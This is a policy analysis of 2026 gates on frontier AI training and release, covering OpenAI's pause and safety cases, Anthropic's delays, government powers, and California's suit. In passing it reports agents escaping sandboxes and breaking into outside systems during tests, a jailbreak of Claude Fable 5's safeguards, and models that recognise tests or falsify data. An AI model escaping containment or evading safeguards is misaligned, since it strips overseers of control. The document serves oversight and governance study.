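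The September pause also covered "internal inference", OpenAI's own running of its models, which resumed along with RL on 1 October, as The Tribune reports. The models therefore presumably did less of the company's research during those eleven days, which a stop to training alone would not have achieved. During the pause, OpenAI's agents attacked the company's research systems and found several flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew that it was dangerous, but had not issued a new version. They have since issued one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

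OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. This delay was twice as long as the pause itself, and until the announcement people outside the company had no public confirmation that training had resumed.

### Safety cases before RL continues

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed using safety cases for decisions about development, including training, as well as deployment.

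Safety cases are an awkward fit for training because the model keeps changing after the developer has made its argument. Suppose Tern's developer writes a safety case on 1 March that depends on Tern being unable to escape its sandbox. By April, reinforcement learning may have taught Tern to find a flaw that lets it out. The developer has to either write a case that covers versions of Tern that don't exist yet or keep renewing the case during training.

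*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI would approve a training run. The documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team then writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to answer it. The reviewers include the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run are accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

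The individual veto here lets a head of safety who isn't convinced stop a run that everyone else wants, whereas the Preparedness Framework's safety panel can only advise. But all of these reviewers work for the company that is waiting for the model. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, and would count an attempted escape as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. thezvi doubts that the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, but thinks it would be far better than existing practice.

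Some of the conditions are specific. For example, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set levels that would block the model from continuing. But the guidelines apply only to RL, so a developer could follow all of them for Tern and still begin pretraining Tern 2 with Tern's help.

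### Anthropic moves pretraining to January

Anthropic put its gate before pretraining. It voluntarily moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He wrote that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

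This comes close to what METR recommended in 2025, since nobody can steal a model that doesn't exist. Anthropic moved more staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, how many remain, and how many Anthropic would have fixed anyway. A single flaw that let attackers reach the weights would matter more than 18,000 out-of-date software packages. It would be more informative to know whether hired attackers could reach the weights before the delay but not after it.

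Anthropic was also holding back models it had already trained. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, and it limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. These holds are easy to confuse with the delay to pretraining. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six-week delay as a delay to a model's release, although the other reports say it applied to pretraining. The difference matters because a model waiting for release already poses the risks that delaying pretraining avoids.

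Releases in existing model lines continued for at least part of the delay. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

### A waiting period

Under its other new measure, Anthropic can still train models that advance the frontier, but will wait 14 days after training each one before using it in research meant to make future models more capable, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

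Suppose Tern finishes training on 1 March. Until 15 March, staff may test it, study its behaviour and have it search the company's network for flaws, but they may not ask it to design the training of Tern 2. They can still give that job to Tern's predecessor. During the wait, the developer therefore loses only Tern's advantage over its predecessor, which may be small or very large.

A wait could slow AI development and give people time to study a model before they rely on its work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei emphasises the first benefit, comparing the wait to a control rod that keeps a nuclear reactor from running out of control. The second is probably more important when the wait is only two weeks. If Tern has a hidden fault, such as a habit of falsifying data, testers have that time to find it before Tern's code and data become part of Tern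 2.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Amodei's offer to slow down is hopelessly small. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the car to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he writes that he had thought Amodei was proposing to slow from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, but now thinks the proposal amounts to slowing only to 85.

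Amodei wants a law that would make frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a model to work on its successor. The wait is meant to stop models from building their successors without human involvement, which Amodei believes they can't do yet but might be able to do soon. With a 90-day wait, Tern could not work on its successor until 30 May. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker.

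Amodei separately proposes ways to slow AI progress more generally. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to both but prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. Amodei rejects a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

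Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that such a plan trusts the regulator too much and would let the leading companies write rules that keep others out. Amodei would apply the law only to developers at or near the frontier, which would protect most small companies. But a company trying to reach the frontier would face the same delays as the leading companies, with much less money.

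### Which model is new, and when has its training ended?

Any waiting rule needs a definition of a new model. A model that "advances the frontier" could be the best its own developer has made or the best anyone has made. Under the second definition, Anthropic would not have to wait if it finished a model that beat all its earlier ones but not Google's best, even though that model could speed up its research considerably. The first definition fits the rule's purpose better, but it could still miss a small model that is no better than the developer's earlier ones and needs so little compute that the developer could run thousands of copies.

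A series of small improvements can also get past a gate. Suppose a wait applies whenever a model gains at least 5 points on a test of research ability, and Tern's developer improves it by 2 points a month. If the developer compares each version with the one before, no version has to wait, although Tern gains 24 points in a year. If it compares each version with the last one that completed a wait, the third update is 6 points ahead and has to wait. Regulators would need to choose the second comparison and keep using a test that the developer hasn't trained the model to pass.

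The end of training is also hard to define. Anthropic's 14 days begin after training, but a checkpoint can be useful long before then. A developer could use a checkpoint of Tern from early February for a month of research on Tern 2 before the 14 days began. Developers also resume training models that they have finished. If every extra day of training restarts the 14-day period, a developer that continually updates a model can never use it to help build the next one. If extra training doesn't restart the period, the developer can declare Tern finished, keep training it, and have a much stronger Tern on the fifteenth day.

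One solution is to apply the wait to a particular checkpoint. The developer would freeze a copy of Tern, have it tested for 14 days, and then use only that copy for research. Any other checkpoint, earlier or later, would need its own wait before it could be used. This would be inconvenient, but it would ensure that testers had examined the exact model doing the research.

### What counts as safety work, and what may a successor inherit?

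Exempting safety work makes sense because researchers have to study the new model to find its faults, and if they waited too, the 14 days would achieve very little. But some work can serve both safety and capability. OpenAI's guidelines recommend using agents to find and repair faulty RL tasks, so that models don't learn to get high scores by cheating. The repairs make training safer, but they probably also make the resulting model more capable, because it has to learn to solve the problems it would otherwise have cheated on.

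A developer could decide such cases by the work's purpose, which makes it easy to label capability research as safety work, or by where the work is used. Under the second rule, anything Tern contributes to Tern 2's training counts as capability research, whatever the reason for it. Tern could still search the company's network for security flaws, but repairing the RL tasks would have to wait. This rule is easier to check but delays some useful safety improvements, so it suits a 14-day wait better than a 90-day one.

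A successor can also benefit from an older model that does no research. It may start from the same base, learn from text the older model wrote, or be graded by it. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI wants developers to be able to identify everything a misaligned model has been used for, such as producing data or grading, so that they can remove the effects if necessary. Records of these uses would also help enforce a waiting period.

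A developer with records can delete a labelled set of training data before pretraining begins, but it is much harder to remove the data's influence from a model already trained on it, or to make researchers forget an idea they got from Tern. Anthropic's rule, as worded, also restricts only Anthropic's own research. If the company sold a new model during the 14 days, a customer could use it for AI research that Anthropic's staff would have to postpone. A law could extend the wait to customers, but the developer would then have to work out which of them were doing AI research.

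### What outsiders can check

The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its security is good enough to start. The blog has the same complaint about the 14 days, because Amodei doesn't say in his essay that anyone will count them or publish a log of what the new model did. Anthropic also draws the line between safety and capability work, although Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge it.

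An earlier disclosure partly supports Anthropic's claim of a delay. On 26 October, five weeks before the essay, Anthropic said in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had recently postponed pretraining a new base model by "more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. The timing of the disclosure also makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay for the essay. The disclosure doesn't establish the exact dates or show that the company would otherwise have been ready in November.

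Embedded evaluators could check more. Anthropic has brought in METR, the biology specialists SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI's four outside assessors can get checkpoints, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI says their work complements its safety cases. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine, among other things, whether training has rewarded models for working against their developer.

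OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi makes a similar complaint about the industry's commitments generally and attributes the shortfall to companies' need to protect their intellectual property.

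Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". He meant this as an argument for legislation, and Tech Trenches uses it to criticize the 14-day rule. Both uses are fair, since a voluntary wait can show that the idea is workable but gives outsiders no way to enforce it.

Checking the wait wouldn't require evaluators to read everything. Anthropic could log each research job that uses the new model and label it as exempt or not. Suppose that 5% of the jobs labelled as safety work were really capability research. If evaluators examined 60 of the exempt jobs at random and could recognise the wrongly labelled ones, the chance that they would find at least one is:

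1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

They would also need to confirm that the log was complete, for example by comparing it with the records of the computers that run the model. For a pretraining delay, the simplest check would be to give evaluators the planned start date before the company decides whether to postpone the run. They could then check the same computer records to see when it began.

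## Which governments can delay or block a model?

Anthropic can cancel its 14-day wait whenever it chooses, because no law requires one. Governments have four powers that could strengthen a gate. They can require a developer to report on a model, require tests of it, ask for a delay, or forbid its release.

To keep a model off the market against its developer's wishes, a government needs the power to forbid its release. Suppose Tern's developer plans a release on 1 March. If the law requires only a report, the developer can file one and release Tern on schedule. If it requires a test, the developer can release Tern even after alarming results, unless the law also sets a standard for passing. Officials can ask for a delay without any law, but the developer can refuse.

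| Jurisdiction | Report | Test | Delay | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, Articles 52, 53 and 55 | Article 55 (by the developer) and Article 92 (by the Commission) | No fixed wait | Article 93, normally after release |
| China | Interim Measures on generative AI, Article 17 | Article 17 | Until the regulator accepts a filing | In practice, by not accepting the filing |
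| California | SB 53, sections 22757.12 and 22757.13 | No, but developers must describe their own tests | No | No |
| New York | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No, but developers must describe their own tests | No | No |
| US federal government | Voluntary | Voluntary | By request, as with GPT-5.6 | Export licences, as with Claude Fable 5 |

### The European Union and China

Developers don't need approval to release a general-purpose model in the European Union. For the most powerful models, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires them to run tests, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the Act's threshold, so the notice can arrive before training ends.

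The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate a model itself, or through independent experts, under Article 92. Under Article 93 it can ask a developer to fix a problem, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer ignores such a request, the Commission can fine it under Article 101, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in EU product-safety law, which include reasons for a decision and normally at least ten working days to respond before it is made, though the Commission can skip that wait in an emergency.

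The EU can block a model, but it normally would do so after the model is on sale. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. But the best-known delays and suspensions of 2026 were the companies' own decisions or came from the US government.

China comes closer to requiring approval. Article 17 of its 2023 Interim Measures requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes most public chatbots. In practice, a company also needs the regulator to accept its filing before it opens the service to the public. The assessment deals mostly with a model's output, including politically forbidden content, and much less with whether the model could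 break out of a sandbox.

Few countries seem ready to run a gate of any kind. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report from a committee led by Chinese and British researchers, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. At most seven of them (fewer than 30%) had fairly stable arrangements for reducing risks, limiting what models may do and controlling deployment. The committee assessed preparedness rather than legal powers, so the figure doesn't show how many countries can forbid a release.

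### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the day they deploy it. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law gives no official the power to stop a release.

However, SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks. If Tern's developer has promised not to release a model that fails a certain hacking test, and then releases one, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation under section 22757.15. A voluntary gate becomes partly enforceable once a company puts it in its framework. The developer can still weaken the promise before the release, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

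In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban and adopted an approach much like California's, although developers must report incidents within 72 hours and register with the state. Under the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a developer that files its documents may release a model even if officials consider it dangerous, as in California.

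### Voluntary review in Washington

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order told officials to design a voluntary framework by 1 August. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that, under the framework, developers could ask whether a model in development counted as a "covered frontier model" and could give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners got it. The government could also help choose those partners.

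Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* quotes a clause that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" based on this testing program. A developer can therefore decline to take part, or join and release its model whatever the government finds.

The testing agreements between developers and CAISI, the American government's testing body, also leave the release decision with the developer. By June 2026, Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. It then promised to give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so that they could test these models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also promised staff and computing power for the tests.

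On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that month, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to Amodei, it also advocates measures similar to embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

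### Who took Claude Fable 5 offline?

In June 2026, Anthropic asked for stronger federal powers. Amodei wanted compulsory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, Axios reported on 10 June in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company's accompanying framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for the government to have the power to "block or deter" releases when the danger of catastrophic harm is significant. On 12 June, the government restricted two of Anthropic's models.

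Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of Glasswing partners. On the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it could share either model with any foreign national. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes.

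The Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to both models. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, which it saw as the only way to obey.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. Its authority came from section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Congress wrote the underlying law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, to control exports, and the law has no test for whether an AI model is safe to sell.

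Researchers at Amazon had prompted the government's action by finding a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

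Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it had tested, so other researchers with the report could repeat the comparison. Outsiders can't examine the government's evidence in the same way. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and by the evening of 12 June officials had provided only verbal evidence. They may have known something they couldn't share, but nothing public shows they did.

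On 26 June, the department let a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5. It also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but stopped more coding requests that were harmless. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

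Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Four weeks earlier, Trump's order had ruled out preclearance under the voluntary program. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the June order and were not legally required to.

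### GPT-5.6 and approval customer by customer

While Fable 5 was still offline, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. According to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Altman told staff on 24 June that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners and would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

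OpenAI agreed, began the limited release within days, and opened GPT-5.6 to the public about two weeks later, on 9 July. In the meantime, the government could turn away individual customers, which gave it more control than a request for delay would have. A rejected hospital, for example, would have had no published standard to meet and no obvious place to appeal.

OpenAI could legally have refused. But its closest rival had just lost two products to a letter with a 90-minute deadline, so refusing would have been a considerable commercial risk. Spencer Fane argues that orders like the one to Anthropic, which carry criminal penalties, make the voluntary system coercive in practice. This seems right as long as companies expect another such letter. OpenAI warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

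### Which laws reach a model that only its developer uses?

A law about releases may never apply to a model that a company keeps for internal use, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compared how the EU's rules, the California and New York laws, and a federal bill treated internal use as of January 2026, and found gaps in all four.

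The EU's rules reach furthest in principle. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and Article 2(6) exempts only those that it develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. If Tern both runs experiments and writes the company's billing software, it probably falls outside the exemption. The duty to report serious incidents also applies throughout a model's life. But developers have to give the Commission a detailed report on a model only when they put it on the market. Before then, the Commission mostly has to rely on the company's general safety framework.

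In California and New York, developers must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. They must also explain how they review those risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. Tern's developer might argue that use by 40 engineers in a company of 5,000 isn't extensive, even if those engineers spend all day using Tern to design its successor. Officials don't receive the underlying test results and can't independently check the summaries.

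The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would test whether models scheme or escape human control, and would let officials demand code, training data and even weights. But officials could penalise a developer only after it released the model outside the company. Kwon and Casper observe that scheming and escape are especially likely inside the company, where models often have fewer safeguards and more access to important systems.

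China's Interim Measures don't apply to organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The American order against Anthropic did restrict internal use, but only according to the user's nationality. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic needed a licence to use Mythos 5, but an American colleague doing the same work did not.

Internal models also change faster than the law was designed for. A company can retrain one every week and connect it to new systems, with no release date to trigger another review. The EU's rules require a new assessment when a model's abilities change significantly, but the developer judges whether a change is significant.

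A harder problem for all these laws is that regulators can't ask about a model they don't know exists. Customers, reviewers and journalists may notice a fault in a model once it is released publicly. Kwon and Casper describe the regulators' problem as circular, because they need information to start an investigation but could get it only by investigating. American nuclear regulators avoid this by stationing inspectors at power plants and giving them access to live monitoring data. Embedded evaluators could do something similar for AI if a law let them report directly to a regulator.

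### Two proposals on one day

Amodei's legislative outline of 30 November would close much of this gap. Its five parts are risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on using AI to build its own successors, and measures to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block their training as well as their deployment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The outline also includes the 60-to-90-day waiting period.

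This goes beyond the "release gate regulation" that Belfield proposed in 2024, although he too thought regulators might eventually approve training runs. When Anthropic objected to the Fable order, it had accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wanted them to use a transparent, fair and clear process, set out in law and based on technical facts.

For Tern, such a process might begin when the developer submits its test results to an agency. The agency would have 30 days to run its own tests and compare the results with a published standard. If it refused permission, it would have to give written reasons, list the fixes it wanted and let the developer appeal to a court. The developer would still lose time, but unlike Anthropic in June, it would know what it had to fix and who would decide whether the fixes had worked.

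Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits would rise as safeguards and people's abilities improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. They argued that even a system that shares human values could slip out of control if people no longer understood it. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes them as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of humanity's future.

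The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing. To decide when a model has reached a limit, OpenAI suggests using its perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p*₁ to the first word that actually comes next, *p*₂ to the second, and so on for *N* words, then:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), where *n* = *N*

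Suppose Tern gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so Tern's perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. Tern is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

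Perplexity alone is a poor basis for a law. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who set out the idea on 22 November, acknowledges that companies' scores are hard to compare and, according to Infocom, that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make Tern much better at hacking through reinforcement learning while its perplexity barely changed. The other tests would have to catch that improvement, and they have all the weaknesses of pre-release tests. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

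Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a great deal. Diario TI notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that crossed the limit. The proposal also gives governments no specific role. Amodei welcomed the perplexity measure as a step towards a common yardstick, so the two proposals could be combined. But Amodei currently wants a law that can stop a developer, while Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on when to stop.

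### Capture, secrecy and a shortage of experts

Both proposals come from companies that the rules would govern, so critics have good reason to worry about regulatory capture, where an industry comes to control the body that oversees it. The risk seems greater in OpenAI's version, because the leading companies would set the standards among themselves, starting from a measure that OpenAI chose. A newcomer would have to meet limits that its established rivals had negotiated.

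Belfield's partial reply is that rules covering only the largest training runs would affect a few very rich companies, for which compliance costs little compared with training. However, those companies could still influence the regulator. Developers could also influence licensed third-party testers that they choose and pay, since a tester that often fails models may lose customers. Anthropic wants governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators and make sure the evaluators have money and access. If the regulator also assigned a tester to each model and paid it from a common fund, testers would depend less on developers.

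The Fable order is the clearest example of the second danger, secret or arbitrary decisions. A government could use the same power to punish a company it disliked. Spencer Fane notes that Amodei had been a target of the administration, and Lutnick addressed his final letter to another Anthropic executive, Tom Brown. This doesn't show that politics caused the order, but the public has no good way to rule that out when the government doesn't publish its reasons. Even the voluntary program is partly secret, because Trump's order calls for a classified process to decide which models the program covers.

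Officials can reasonably reply that some secrecy and speed are necessary. A public hearing about a way around a model's safeguards could teach attackers the method while the model was still available. But a law can allow for emergencies and still require review. An agency could suspend a model for 14 days and give the developer its evidence in confidence, but it would have to persuade a judge before extending the suspension. Under such a rule, a judge would have heard Anthropic's case before the 18 days were over.

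The third danger is that an agency has too few experts. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reviews a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that CAISI's capacity to keep up would limit how effective the gate is.

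Suppose an agency can properly test eight models a year and developers submit twelve. If models can be released before testing is finished, four a year reach the public without a full review. If they must wait, the backlog grows by four a year, and developers will press the agency to test less thoroughly. The choice of rule determines who is harmed by the shortage of testing capacity, but only more testers or fewer submissions would end it.

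Belfield expected each company to carry out very large training runs only once or twice a year, which would make the work manageable. But OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Licensed private testers could add capacity, and so could the staff and computing power that Anthropic has promised the government. Anthropic's help makes capture more likely, because the agency would depend on a company whose models it has to judge.

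Even a well-staffed agency needs clear definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a 2022 American law that requires companies to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, officials still hadn't settled which incidents count. A law that let an agency block models posing "unacceptable risk" could have the same problem, and every disputed case would also delay a product.

### What California's suit can do that a gate can't

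California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, about four months after the attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

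The state claims that OpenAI broke California's general law against unfair competition and that its testing was a public nuisance, a wrong that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim depends on a law written for AI. Bonta argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on either claim.

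A gate would have required OpenAI to show before the test that its sandbox was good enough. California must now prove in court that OpenAI broke the law, and a ruling can't undo the break-in. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). If he is right, someone with the power to examine OpenAI's plans in June could have prevented it, but they would have had to spot a flaw that OpenAI's own security staff missed.

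The suit has advantages too. It covers conduct during testing, which a release gate would have missed, and the state didn't need a specialist agency to approve anything in advance. Bonta could also demand information, and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. The 80 incidents he counts are OpenAI's reports of losing control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

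The fines alone may not change much. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted one violation for each of the 80 incidents, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger total, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

Bonta is also asking for a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices. If a judge forbade the company to test hacking models until an independent expert had approved their isolation, liability for past harm would have led to a gate on future tests. The order would bind only OpenAI. Anthropic, Google and Meta, whose models also broke into outside systems during tests, could continue testing under their own rules.

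## Do companies keep gates that cost them?

Most of the gates that companies kept in 2026 relied only on the companies' own promises. A company that keeps such a gate can lose sales and time to a rival without one, so it matters whether companies keep their promises when those losses grow.

### Two companies with finished models

Suppose Tern's developer has a rival that makes another invented model, Heron. Both models are ready to sell but need two more months of safety work. Each company must either wait or ship now. The table gives invented payoffs in points, which combine revenue, market position and the company's own losses if its model causes an accident. The payoff to Tern's developer comes first in each pair.

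| | Heron's developer waits | Heron's developer ships |
|---|---|---|
| Tern's developer waits | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| Tern's developer ships | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

If Heron's developer waits, Tern's developer gets 10 by shipping and 8 by waiting. If Heron's developer ships, Tern's developer gets 4 by shipping and 2 by waiting. Shipping is 2 points better either way, so Tern's developer ships. Heron's developer faces the same payoffs and also ships. Each gets 4, but would have got 8 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs leave out harm to everyone else, so two hasty releases could be far worse for the world than the table shows.

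A promise to wait doesn't help if neither company can check it. But suppose each can see the other preparing a launch early enough to launch on the same day. Breaking the promise now earns 4 instead of 10, because the rival follows at once, and 4 is worse than the 8 from waiting. The check doesn't have to be perfect. If Heron's developer notices the preparations in time with probability *q*, Tern's developer can expect this from shipping early:

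4*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 − 6*q*

That is less than 8 whenever *q* is above 1/3. With a bigger prize for being first, the check would have to be more reliable.

Verification can keep an agreement going but can't start one, because Tern's developer should still ship if it expects its rival to ship anyway. A law that always fined developers 3 points for shipping early would make waiting better whatever the rival did. If regulators caught only half of all violations, the fine would have to be more than 4 points.

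A reward for caution can persuade a company to wait, just as a fine can. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. If a reputation for caution brought Tern's developer more than 2 points' worth of staff and customers, it would wait even if its rival didn't. Amodei concedes that the approach works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

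Two companies can also keep their agreement and lose to a third that never joined. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, raises the same problem for countries. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as competition allowed.

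### What happened to the promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of stronger models, or delay their deployment, whenever it could not meet its own safety standards for them. It would do so whatever its rivals did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was near. In the table's terms, Anthropic was promising to accept 2 points if it had to.

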